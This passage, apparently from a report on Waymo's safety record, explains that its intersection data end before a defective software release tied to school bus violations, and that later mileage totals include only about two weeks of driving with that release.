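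The intersection figures also end in January 2025, before the software release that caused the school bus violations. Waymo's later totals cover 127 million miles through September 2025, with serious-injury crashes still about 90% below the human benchmark. But the defective release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, so these totals include only about two weeks of driving with it.
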